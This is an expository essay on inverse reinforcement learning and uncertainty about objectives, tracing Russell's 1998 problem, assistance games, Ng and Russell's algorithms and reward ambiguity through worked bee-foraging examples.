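# Inverse reinforcement learning as an independent source of uncertainty about objectives

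## Rewards, policies and two kinds of uncertainty about an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed it in 1998, with animals, people and machine learners in mind. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses ranging from predicting taxi routes to teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, defined what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a machine serves a person whose objective it does not know. *AssistanceZero* (2025) proposes these games as an alternative to the usual training of AI assistants on human feedback.

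Russell's 1998 problem and assistance games both involve an unknown objective. In Russell's problem, the objective belongs to the agent being observed, whereas in an assistance game it is the one the machine itself has to serve.

### A bee with two places to feed

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that makes one decision after another. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

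Suppose a bee leaves its hive to feed once. A patch of clover is one flight away, and an orchard is two flights away, with a stop at a hedge in between. The states are the hive, the hedge, the clover and the orchard, and the actions are the flights between them. The reward function gives each state a number: 4 for the clover, 5 for the orchard and 0 for the other two. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state, such as "fly from the hive to the hedge, and from the hedge to the orchard".

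The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on:

V(s₀) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ is the state one step later, and so on, and E is the average over chance outcomes. With γ at 0.9, the clover policy is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to a bee at the hive and the orchard policy is worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so the orchard policy is optimal. For a less patient bee, with γ at 0.7, the clover policy is better, at 2.8 to 2.45. It is also better for the patient bee if wind ruins one orchard trip in five, because the orchard policy is then worth only 3.24. The best policy changes across these cases while the reward function stays the same, which is one reason researchers would rather know an agent's reward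 function than its policy.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions in different states, receives rewards and searches for a policy of high value. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inverts this, as Arora and Doshi put it. It uses only states and actions to infer a reward function that best explains them. Andrew Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

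For the bee, that means watching it fly to the orchard and asking which rewards would make this the best choice. If the clover is worth 4, γ is 0.9 and the air is still, the orchard must be worth at least 4.44. It might be worth 5 or 500, and more flights of the same kind would not narrow this down.

Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, generalises this asymmetry. With unlimited data, an observer can learn how an environment works, such as how often the wind ruins a trip, but cannot learn the agent's goal without also assuming something about how goals produce behaviour. That assumption is the behaviour model, and every IRL method has one. The simplest is that the agent always acts optimally.

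### Beliefs and hidden states

An observer who is unsure can put numbers on it. Say a biologist considers two explanations of the bee's flights: it is after as much nectar as possible, or it prefers to feed close to home. Before watching, she gives each a probability of one half. This is her prior. Her behaviour model is that a nectar-seeking bee flies to the orchard nine times in ten and a home-loving bee twice in ten. She then sees one flight to the orchard. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each prior probability by the probability of what she saw, and to rescale so that the results add up to one:

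0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

This new probability for the nectar explanation is her posterior. A second flight to the orchard raises it to about 0.95. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir formulated IRL this way, with a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single answer. The posterior's accuracy depends on the behaviour model, and a biologist with a different idea of how often home-loving bees stray would reach a different posterior from the same flights.

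Unlike the biologist, who only watches, an agent that has to act while part of the state is hidden faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It keeps a probability distribution over whatever it cannot see, usually called its belief, and picks actions by their expected value under that belief. Suppose the bee cannot tell from the hive whether the orchard is still in bloom. If the probability that it is in bloom is *q*, the trip has an expected value of 4.05*q*, and the bee should prefer the clover unless *q* is above about 0.89. Actions in a POMDP can also be valuable for the information they provide. If the bee could smell the orchard's blossom from the hedge, flying there would have some value even on days when the orchard turned out to be bare.

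The hidden part of the state in a POMDP can be a goal. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) modeled a software assistant that observes the world and the user's actions but not what the user is trying to do. The user's goal is a component of the state that stays fixed during a task, and each action the user takes is evidence about it.

### Two definitions

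Let θ (theta) stand for whatever determines a reward function, such as the name of a goal or a list of weights on speed and safety.

Observer's uncertainty means not knowing another agent's θ. The observer may have its own task, such as estimating θ accurately, but it knows what that task is. The value of θ does not itself make anything better or worse for the observer.

Objective uncertainty means that θ is part of the reward the machine itself must maximise, and that learning more about θ could change what it ought to do. The machine ranks its actions by expected reward, averaged over its belief about θ.

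Both kinds of uncertainty can involve the same posterior. A biologist and a robot might both assign a probability of 0.82 to the same hypothesis about the same agent. The two kinds differ in whether the uncertain party's own payoff depends on θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if a robot will get no more evidence about the human's reward, its best policy is to maximise the average of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. It then behaves just like a robot whose designers had specified that average as the known reward. Its remaining uncertainty about the objective would make a further difference to its behaviour only if it could still get more evidence.

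A machine that is uncertain about its objective still has a fixed goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a robot that watches a person in the morning and infers a desire for coffee. If the robot adopted the inferred reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself, which would not help the person. They instead fix the robot's objective as maximizing the human's reward and leave the robot uncertain about what that reward is.

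### The biologist, the driver and the helper

The bee example comes from real research. Researchers were building reinforcement-learning models of bee foraging by the mid-1990s, and lecturers at McGill University still use bee foraging as an example of the scientific use of IRL. The biologist has only the observer's kind of uncertainty. She may well have a reason to wait before publishing, because another week of flights would sharpen her posterior, and she could move the flowers to see what the bee does. But those reasons come from her own objective, an accurate account of bees, which she knows perfectly well. She wants to report the bee's reward and is not trying to get the bee more nectar.

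A robot that learns to drive by watching a driver is harder to classify. The Encyclopedia of Machine Learning's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* entry lists speed, following distance, lane preference and distance from the curb among the things a good driver trades off. Few people could write down how much of one they would give up for another. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, illustrates this by asking students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the machine watch an expert and assumed that the expert was maximising some weighted sum of known features.

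Those weights are unknown and affect how the robot should drive, but in the simplest design the robot's uncertainty about its objective is temporary. The designers collect demonstrations, use IRL to choose a reward function that fits them, and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on that function. Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) explains that once the right reward function has been found, the remaining problem is a standard search for a policy. From then on, the robot treats the reward as given. On a road unlike any in the demonstrations, it drives by the chosen weights, however poorly the data supported them, and it has no way to ask the driver a question. The designers would have to choose to keep the posterior and let the robot request another demonstration, which it could then have a reason to do.

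The helper has such a reason from the start. Suppose a kitchen robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to its user wanting coffee and 0.4 to tea. The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and the annoyance of a question subtracts 1. Making coffee at once is worth 6 on average and asking first is worth 9, so the robot should ask. If the probability of coffee were 0.95, making it at once would be worth 9.5, so the robot should not ask. In general, the robot should ask when the probability of a mistake, multiplied by the value the mistake would lose, is greater than the value lost by asking. Both drinks need hot water, so the robot can put the kettle on before it asks.

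In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to assistants based on language models. Their system updates a belief about what the user means and simulates possible answers to a question. It asks only if the expected result, minus the penalty for asking, is better than that of acting now. They point out that a question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still be worthless if no answer would improve the outcome. Asking first also often gains nothing when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. In the kitchen example, if the penalty for sending back the wrong cup were only 1, the robot at 0.6 should just make coffee. On a benchmark of household tasks, the system satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences, against 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions,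 and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did around 6 per cent better than a policy of always asking. Language models played the users, so the figures are better evidence about the decision rule than about how people react to being questioned.

Waiting works in much the same way. In the model of Fern and colleagues, the assistant can do nothing on its turn and learn from what the user does next. If the user reaches for the tea tin, the assistant no longer needs to ask what the user wants. Hadfield-Menell considers a case with higher stakes, in which a robot can carry out a proposed action, switch itself off, or first show the action to a human who can stop it. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by showing it, but if the robot is uncertain and expects the human to choose sensibly, showing the action is the best option. The more often the human chooses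 badly, the less reason the robot has to show the action, so uncertainty alone does not guarantee that a machine will defer.

### What "could have" means

By 2016, when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published their game, another group had been thinking about the goals of very capable machines for about fifteen years. Eliezer Yudkowsky had begun his Friendly AI programme, which aimed to give such machines goals that are good for people, around 2001. The historical question is whether work on IRL led to the idea of objective uncertainty without help from that tradition. If it had help, one can still ask whether it could have produced the idea alone, though people can mean quite different things by that.

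They may mean that the mathematics was sufficient, so that the definitions and theorems of IRL, combined with the ordinary theory of MDPs and POMDPs, are enough to derive a machine that is unsure of its own objective. This claim depends on what had been written down and when, not on anyone's motives. There is some reason to think it is true. Hadfield-Menell describes his models as "simple extensions to standard formulations", and Fern and colleagues had put a hidden goal into a POMDP before 2016. But extensions tend to look simple after someone has made them, and Fern and colleagues' model may not count as a product of IRL because it grew out of work on software assistants.

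Or they may mean that the researchers' aims would have led them there. A biologist who wants to explain a bee's flights can stop once she has the reward function, as can an engineer who wants a car to drive like its teacher once it drives well. Neither has much use for a machine that remains uncertain about its objective. People who build assistants do, and their reasons need not involve dangerous AI. Fern and colleagues, for example, wrote about sorting email and helping people with disabilities through their daily chores. The evidence on this point is what researchers said they wanted and which problems they left for later.

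The most demanding claim is that, without Friendly AI, IRL researchers would probably have arrived at much the same idea, perhaps a few years later. Good motives are not enough to establish this, and neither is sufficient mathematics, since a field can have every tool it needs for a step and not take it for decades. Better evidence would include near misses, independent discoveries and some record of who was reading whom. The imagined history would also still have to include people who worried about powerful machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open their paper with a warning about machines that pursue the wrong purpose, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in 1960, some four decades before Yudkowsky's programme.

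## Russell's 1998 proposal and its scientific motives

Russell posed the problem in a short conference abstract about learning agents in uncertain environments. An observer must determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given a record of the agent's behaviour over time, a record of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment.

The sensory record matters because an agent can respond only to what it perceives. A bee that flies past clover in plain view probably wants something else, but if tall grass hides the clover, the flight isn't evidence of how much the bee likes it. The model of the environment matters because a reward explains an action through the action's consequences. An observer can make sense of a bee's flight to a hedge with no nectar only by knowing about the orchard behind it.

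IRL was only part of the abstract. Of the 23 works Russell cited, 14 are about reinforcement learning, probabilistic networks and decisions with incomplete information. They include a 1965 paper by Karl Åström on controlling a system whose state is only partly visible, and a 1995 paper on POMDPs Russell wrote with his student Ronald Parr. The other nine come from biology, psychology, economics and decision analysis. None of the 23 is about the dangers of intelligent machines.

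So by 1998 Russell had discussed both the mathematics of hidden states and the problem of unknown rewards in one short text. Treating the reward as the hidden part of the state would have been a small mathematical step. But the hidden states in the literature on that mathematics were mostly facts about the world, such as a robot's position, and the unknown reward in Russell's text belonged to an animal or a person under study.

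Russell's 1998 proposal cites labour economics and the physiology of horses. He had already looked beyond computer science when he and Peter Norvig were writing their 1994 textbook, which set out to connect AI with statistics, operations research and economics. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, recalls that most AI researchers had not heard of Markov decision processes at the time, though people in those other fields had studied such decisions for decades.

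### Songbirds, horses and guesses about reward

Anyone who builds a reinforcement-learning model of an animal has to supply the reward. In a 1995 paper that Russell cited, Kenji Doya and Terrence Sejnowski modelled a young songbird as a learner that varies its song and gets a higher reward the closer it comes to the tutor's song it remembers. This reward is a sensible guess about the bird's goal, but the modellers specified it by hand.

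Two papers on horses, both in Russell's list, illustrate how such a guess can go wrong. In 1981 Donald Hoyt and Richard Taylor trained horses to walk, trot and gallop at speeds where they would normally change gait, then measured how much oxygen they used on a treadmill. Each gait had a speed at which covering a given distance took the least energy, and horses moving freely tended to stay near those speeds. These results suggested that horses choose their gait to save energy.

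Ten years later, Claire Farley and Taylor put weights on horses' backs. The horses changed from a trot to a gallop at a lower speed than they did without the weights, but at the same level of force on their muscles and bones. This suggests that force triggers the change, perhaps because limiting peak force reduces the risk of injury.

Both explanations are claims about the horse's reward function, and both fit much of what unloaded horses do. Distinguishing them required an experiment that changed the horse's circumstances. A modeller who had written "minimise energy" into the reward function at the start would have had no reason to run that experiment.

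### What a flight costs a bee

Russell was also interested in agents that trade several things off against each other, as a driver does with speed and safety.

Even a reward that depends on one attribute can have an unexpected shape. Russell cited a 1995 model of bee foraging by Read Montague and colleagues, in which the reward from a flower rose with the amount of nectar but levelled off as the amount grew. This explained why real bees preferred flowers that always held 2 microlitres of nectar to flowers of another colour, a third of which held 6 microlitres and the rest none, even though the average was the same. If the reward were the square root of the volume, for example, a steady flower would be worth 1.41 and a risky one only 0.82 on average.

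With a second attribute, the observer also needs to know the exchange rate between the two. Suppose the bee can fly once to a clover patch holding 4 units of nectar, or twice to an orchard holding 5. It is perfectly patient, but the effort of each flight offsets *w* units of nectar. The clover is worth 4 − *w* and the orchard is worth 5 − 2*w*, so if the bee chooses the orchard, the biologist learns only that *w* is below 1. The biologist can then add nectar to the clover a little at a time. If the bee switches when the clover reaches 4.4, then 4.4 − *w* = 5 − 2*w*, so *w* is 0.6.

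No one could have worked out the 0.6 just by thinking about bees. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives, which Russell also cited, describes how to get such numbers from people by asking how much of one thing they would give up for more of another. Bees cannot answer such questions, so an analyst has to infer the numbers from their behavior.

However, a bee that finds flying effortless but has a discount factor of 0.88 would switch at the same point, because 0.88 × 5 = 4.4. The biologist would need a different experiment to tell effort from impatience. She could hold the bee at the hedge for a while without making it fly any further, which should deter only the impatient bee.

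Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that this is a general problem. They considered an observer who has unlimited data but interprets it with the wrong behaviour model. They counted the inferred reward as close enough if it had the same optimal policies as the true reward or, on a stricter test, ranked all policies in the same order. An observer who assumes perfect optimality is easily misled. It is safer to assume Boltzmann rationality, where better actions are more probable but not certain, because the inferred reward is then still close enough when the assumption is moderately wrong. But under all three standard behaviour models, a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how the environment works can lead the observer to a reward that fails these tests. Skalse and Abate were somewhat surprised by the result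 for the discount factor, which researchers often choose more or less arbitrarily. Zheng (2023), in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treats the discount factor as another unknown to infer and applies the idea to animal behaviour.

The bee does not need to do arithmetic for any of this. In *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Russell gives the example of an eyelid that closes when a finger comes towards it. The brain does not compute the expected utility of closing the eye, but the reflex produces the same action that such a computation would. An observer can therefore describe the behaviour as if it maximised a utility function. Russell adds that this description works only if the agent makes no mistakes, and that people do make them because many real decisions are too hard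 for anyone to optimise.

### Engineers and economists had asked before

The engineer Rudolf Kalman worked backwards from behaviour to an objective before Russell did. In 1964 he asked when a given control law is optimal for some cost function. He studied linear systems with quadratic costs, and a one-dimensional case is enough to illustrate the question.

Imagine a pole that someone is trying to keep upright. Let *x* be its tilt and *u* the corrective push. Left alone, the pole falls further the more it tilts:

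dx/dt = x + u

The controller pushes back in proportion to the tilt, so that u = −kx, and any *k* above 1 keeps the pole up. Now suppose that the controller is minimising the total over time of qx² + ru², where *q* is the price of tilt and *r* is the price of effort. The standard solution for the best *k* gives

k² − 2k = q/r

Engineers normally start with *q* and *r* and solve for *k*. Kalman instead started with *k* and asked which *q* and *r*, if any, would make it optimal. A controller with *k* = 3 behaves as though it gave tilt three times as much weight as effort. The weights could be 3 and 1 or 300 and 100, since only their ratio affects behaviour. A controller with *k* = 1.5 also keeps the pole up, but the left-hand side is then −0.75, so no positive weight on tilt could make its behaviour optimal. Behaviour can therefore be serviceable without optimising any objective in the class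 under consideration.

With many dimensions, *q* and *r* become matrices. Stephen Boyd and colleagues showed in a 1994 book how to turn the search for them into a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. In this version, the observer had the complete control law and an exact model of the system, and knew that the cost was quadratic, so only the weights were unknown.

Researchers now use the term "inverse optimal control" rather loosely. Arora and Doshi use it for learning a mapping from an agent's states to its actions. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, use it for the case where the cost is known and the observer must infer the dynamics the agent assumes.

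Economists had a harder task because they worked from messy records of real decisions. They had long inferred people's preferences from their choices, but as Skalse and Abate note, work on eliciting preferences mostly deals with single decisions. Structural estimation extended the idea to decisions that unfold over time. In a 1978 paper on labour demand that Russell cited, Thomas Sargent assumed that firms plan ahead and find it costly to change the size of their workforce. He estimated the parameters of the firms' decision problem from American data on employment, overtime and wages.

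Russell also cited the economist John Rust, for a paper on whether people behave according to Bellman's principle, the rule that an agent's remaining decisions should be optimal from its current state, whatever it has done so far. Rust's best-known study, from 1987, was about Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher had to decide which buses needed a new engine. Rust had the mileages and replacement dates, and wanted to know what costs would make Zurcher's decisions sensible.

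Zurcher could see and hear things about an engine that were not in Rust's data. Rust treated these as random influences on each decision. With the particular random distribution that he chose, the probability of an action takes a simple form:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing well afterwards. Rust looked for the costs that made Zurcher's actual record most probable. IRL researchers use the same formula for Boltzmann rationality, although in Rust's account Zurcher is acting on information that the economist lacks, not making errors. Rust could not determine Zurcher's discount factor from the data and had to fix it in advance, which is the same problem as with the bees.

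Economists inferred costs from behavior to predict what people would do under new conditions. If the price of an engine doubles, Zurcher's past replacements are a poor guide to what he will do next, but someone who knows his costs can work out his new policy. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with much the same argument for inferring rewards instead of policies.

In structural estimation, economic theory supplied the form of the objective, so only a few numbers were unknown. Russell's problem allowed any reward function in any environment that the observer could model. It could therefore be applied to bees and horses, for which nobody had an equivalent of profit, but this generality also made a definite answer much harder to get, as Ng and Russell found two years later.

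### People, worms and fireflies

Some later research did what Russell had hoped for. In work from 2009 that Arora and Doshi link to his proposal, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum studied how people infer goals. Participants watched an animated figure move through a simple maze with several possible destinations and judged where it was heading. Baker and his colleagues compared these judgements with a model that applies Bayes' rule to the figure's movements, on the assumption that it plans more or less rationally. They call this inverse planning. Versions of the model predicted people's judgements well across three experiments, though the best version depended on the task. In one experiment, the best version allowed the figure's goal to change along the way.

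In this work the IRL-like inference is a theory of what happens in the participants' heads. The psychologists were observing observers.

Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 study by Shoichiro Yamaguchi and colleagues as an example of IRL applied to animals. The study used the roundworm *C. elegans*, which learns to seek out a temperature at which it was well fed and avoid one at which it was starved. Yamaguchi and colleagues recorded worms crawling on a surface with a temperature gradient and inferred which combinations of temperature and temperature change the worms treated as valuable. Fed worms appeared to use both kinds of information and to follow two strategies: heading for a particular temperature and moving along a line of constant temperature. Starved worms appeared to use only the absolute temperature. The researchers then repeated the analysis on worms that lacked particular heat-sensing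 neurons, using the inferred reward to study which parts of the nervous system the strategies relied on.

Larger animals may also misunderstand the task that the experimenter has set. Daptardar and colleagues assume that an animal acts optimally according to its own internal model of the world, which may be wrong. They developed their method, inverse rational control, around a neuroscience task in which the subject moves through a virtual world to catch a "firefly" that flashes briefly and disappears. The subject must track its own movement from noisy visual cues, and it gets a reward if it stops close enough to where the firefly was. A subject that keeps stopping short might dislike the effort of going further, or it might overestimate its speed and think that it has arrived.

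To separate such explanations, Daptardar and colleagues treat the subject as solving a POMDP whose unknown parameters describe the subject's rewards and its assumptions about how the world moves and how reliable its senses are. They first train neural networks to act well for a wide range of parameter values, which gives them a large family of hypothetical subjects, each rational given its own rewards and assumptions. They then search for the one whose behaviour best matches the recorded actions, while estimating what the subject believed at each moment.

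When both the rewards and the assumed dynamics are unknown, they generally have no unique solution, so the method relies on a small family of models. In tests of the method on simulated subjects, whose true parameters the researchers knew, it recovered those parameters about as accurately as the limited data allowed. Daptardar and colleagues warn that a good fit to a real animal would not prove that the animal belongs to the model family.

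The animal does not know exactly where the firefly is, and the researcher does not know what the animal wants or believes. Inverse rational control therefore combines POMDPs with unknown rewards, as assistance games do, but neither the animal nor the researcher is uncertain about its own objective.

Bees are still popular subjects. *Buzz, Choose, Forget* (2025) models individual bees choosing between the left and right arms of a Y-shaped maze, where the reward depends on one piece of contextual information. It combines bandit algorithms, simple learners that repeatedly choose between options and adjust to the rewards, with measures of how closely their choices match a real bee's. The aim is to explain and predict each bee's policy, however skilled the bee is. This is closer to imitation learning than to Russell's problem, because the researchers want the bee's policy and can get it without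 inferring a reward. Hadfield-Menell, speaking to the Future of Life Institute, described IRL as behaviour modelling with an added assumption that the behaviour comes from an agent. That assumption helps mainly when predicting behaviour in new environments, which the Y-maze study does little of.

### Whether an observer has a reason to help

Daptardar and colleagues describe their overarching goal as scientific. An observer with that goal has some reason not to help. If the biologist carried nectar to the hive, the bees might well stop flying to the orchard, and she would learn nothing more about how much of a burden the flights are to them.

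In people, working out what someone wants and helping them often go together. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian describes experiments in which an adult reaches for a clothes peg that is too far away, or tries to open a cabinet with both hands full. Children of about 18 months work out what the adult is trying to do and go over to help. Christian compares the children's inference to IRL. But nothing in the inference makes the child hand over the peg, since a child who wanted the peg could use the same inference to get to it first.

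In one application that Arora and Doshi list, the learner works out the preferences and route of patrolling guards in order to slip past them. In another, a self-driving car that has to merge into heavy traffic infers how the driver in the next lane weighs speed against safety. The other driver's reward affects how well the car does only because it helps predict what the driver will do. If the driver had quite different preferences, the car might merge at a different moment, but it would still be trying to merge safely.

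Christian's most uncomfortable example is an acquaintance with an alcohol addiction, who noticed that an app had learned to show pictures of alcohol because they held the person's attention. Whatever method the app used, it had found a real pattern in the person's behaviour and used it in a way the person did not want.

Economists probably come closest to having a reason to build a helper. Skalse and Abate mention public policy as one use for inferred preferences, and if a government wants to make people better off, its uncertainty about their preferences is uncertainty about its own objective. But the economist's work can end with the estimates. Structural estimation is a method for obtaining them, and the government must still decide whether to act on them at once or keep asking. Russell himself had a practical purpose in mind by 2015, when he suggested in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of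 an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* that machines might use IRL to acquire an approximation of human values.

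## Reward ambiguity: many objectives fit the same behaviour

Russell's 1998 abstract posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning but gave no method for solving it. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published three methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They started with an observer who knows what the agent would do in every state and exactly how the environment works. Even this observer cannot work out the agent's reward function, because too many reward functions fit the agent's behaviour. According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Russell had already observed in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed, meaning here that it has no unique solution.

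### The condition for a policy to be optimal

Ng and Russell first asked which reward functions would make a given policy optimal. They assumed a finite number of states and a reward that depends only on the state. Let a₁ be the action the policy picks in each state, even if that means a different movement in each one. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under a₁, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Let R and V be lists of the reward and the value of each state.

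The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next:

V = R + γP₁V

Solving for V gives

V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

A policy is optimal if and only if the agent could never gain by taking some other action once and then going back to the policy. The agent gets the reward of its present state whatever it does, so a different action can help only by leading somewhere better. For a₁ to be optimal, the next state must therefore have at least as high an expected value under a₁ as under any other action *a*:

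P₁V ≥ PₐV

Substituting the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

This condition has to hold in every state and for every alternative action. The observer knows everything on the left except R, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities in R, and any reward function that satisfies all of them fits the behaviour.

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good and therefore optimal. The same is true of any other constant reward.

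Imagine a bee with two neighbouring patches, clover and an orchard. At each step it can stay where it is or fly to the other patch. A biologist sees it fly from the clover to the orchard and stay there. Under this policy the orchard has a value of R(orchard)/(1 − γ), and the clover has a value of R(clover) + γR(orchard)/(1 − γ). The first minus the second is R(orchard) − R(clover), so the whole condition comes down to

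R(orchard) ≥ R(clover)

whatever the discount factor. Rewards of 0 for the clover and 1 for the orchard fit, and so do 3 and 500. So do −10 and −9, for a bee that is miserable in both places, and 7 and 7, for a bee that does not care.

The biologist could require the bee's policy to be strictly better than the alternatives. This rules out constant rewards but little else. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if one reward function makes the observed policy strictly best, infinitely many do, even when those that differ only in scale are counted as the same.

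Sometimes the condition rules out too many reward functions. Suppose the bee flies back and forth between the patches forever. Leaving either patch is optimal only if the other has at least as high a value, so the two values must be equal, which is possible only if the rewards are equal too. The only explanation left is that the bee is indifferent. A sensible biologist would instead suspect that her model is wrong. Perhaps the flowers run out of nectar, and the state should have recorded how full they were.

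An observer usually has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. Komanduru and Honorio find that in cases like this, where no reward makes the policy strictly best, she would need infinitely many observations to be sure that her inferred reward makes the policy optimal in the real environment. In the more usual case a finite number is enough, and it grows roughly with the square of the number of states. These observations improve her knowledge of the environment but do not help her determine which of the fitting rewards is the true one.

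### How Ng and Russell chose one reward

Ng and Russell called the existence of so many solutions "degeneracy" and proposed to remove it with some "natural heuristics". Their first algorithm, for a known policy and a table of rewards, is a linear programme. This is a problem of making a linear quantity as large as possible subject to linear inequalities, and computers can solve it efficiently. The programme looks for the R that maximises

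(sum of the margins in all states) − λ × (sum of |R(s)| over all states)

subject to the optimality condition and to a limit on the size of each reward, |R(s)| ≤ Rmax.

The margin in a state is the expected value of the next state under a₁ minus its expected value under the next-best action. Maximising it favours rewards that make the observed policy clearly better than other policies. Without the limit Rmax, scaling up all the rewards could make the margins arbitrarily large. The penalty λ favours simple rewards and tends to set most of them to zero.

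For the bee, the margin in both patches is R(orchard) − R(clover). If Rmax is 1 and λ is 0.5, the programme maximises

2(R(orchard) − R(clover)) − 0.5(|R(orchard)| + |R(clover)|)

and the answer is 1 for the orchard and −1 for the clover. Nothing the bee did suggests that it dislikes clover. The −1 is there because lowering the clover's reward widens the margins by more than the penalty costs. If λ is above 2, the penalty wins and both rewards are zero, which is the useless answer that the heuristics were supposed to avoid.

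While both patches are open, the bee should go to the orchard, where the reward is 1, whether the reward for clover is −1 or 0.5. But suppose someone puts a net over the orchard, so that the bee can only feed on clover or stay in the hive, where the reward is 0. It should stay in the hive if the reward for clover is −1 and go out if it is 0.5. Predicting behaviour under new conditions was one of the reasons for inferring rewards, but here the prediction depends on the heuristic used to choose between them rather than on the bee's observed behaviour.

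The second algorithm is for environments with too many states to list, such as a car's position and speed. Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

Each φ measures something about the state, and the weights α are unknown. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum with the same weights, so the problem is still linear. With infinitely many states there are infinitely many inequalities, so the algorithm checks only a sample. The true reward may not be a weighted sum of the chosen features, so there may be no weights that make the policy optimal. The algorithm therefore allows violations of the inequalities but counts them double. Keeping each weight between −1 and 1 stops the rewards from growing without limit.

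The third algorithm is for an observer who has only some recorded trajectories and does not know the full policy. It needs a way of simulating the environment, and works as follows:

1. Estimate from the recordings how much of each feature the expert accumulates, with later steps discounted. Do the same for a randomly chosen policy.
2. Find the weights that make the expert's value exceed the other policy's by as much as possible.
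3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
4. Add that policy to the list of rivals and go back to step 2, now comparing the expert with all of them.

Parr tells his students that this algorithm was not very practical or efficient but was an important first step. Abbeel and Ng later used the comparison of accumulated features to match an expert's performance.

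### The experiments

Ng and Russell's first experiment, described in the lecture slides *1. Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning 2. Apprenticeship* (hosted by Sambuz), used a five-by-five grid. The agent started in the bottom-left corner and got a reward of 1 in the top-right corner and 0 everywhere else. It could move in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moved at random. Ng and Russell gave their first algorithm the optimal policy and the transition probabilities. The Gradient explains that the reward the algorithm recovered became simpler as they raised λ.

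They tested the second algorithm on the "mountain car", a standard problem in which a car has to get out of a valley. In one version, the car lost 1 for every step until it reached the top of the hill. In the other, it received a reward of 1 at the bottom of the valley and 0 elsewhere. The features were 26 evenly spaced, overlapping bumps, which the algorithm could add up to approximate many shapes of reward. In both versions, the algorithm found roughly the right shape.

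The third experiment was a continuous version of the grid. The agent moved 0.2 at a time around a square with sides of length 1, with some random drift, and got a reward of 1 in one corner region. For each policy the algorithm used 5,000 trajectories of 30 steps. The best policy for the reward it recovered disagreed with the true optimal policy 3 to 10 per cent of the time. But when Ng and Russell scored the two policies by the true reward, they found no significant difference.

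The algorithms worked, but in favourable conditions. In most of these problems the true reward was zero outside one small region, and the penalty in the first algorithm favours rewards of this kind. Recovering the reward of a driver who trades off speed against safety would have been a harder test. The continuous-grid comparison also used the same environment as the demonstrations, where a wrong reward does no harm if it leads to good behaviour.

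Each algorithm returns a single reward function. Someone who receives rewards of −1 and 1 for the two patches cannot tell that 0.5 and 1 would have fitted equally well. Ng and Russell's first step, though, was to characterise the whole set of fitting rewards, and researchers eventually returned to that set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, credit a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues with recasting IRL as estimating the whole feasible set, which postpones the choice of a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir had meanwhile used a probability distribution over rewards instead, and in hindsight one can read the linear programme of 2000 as a simple Bayesian estimate.

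### Rewards that cancel out

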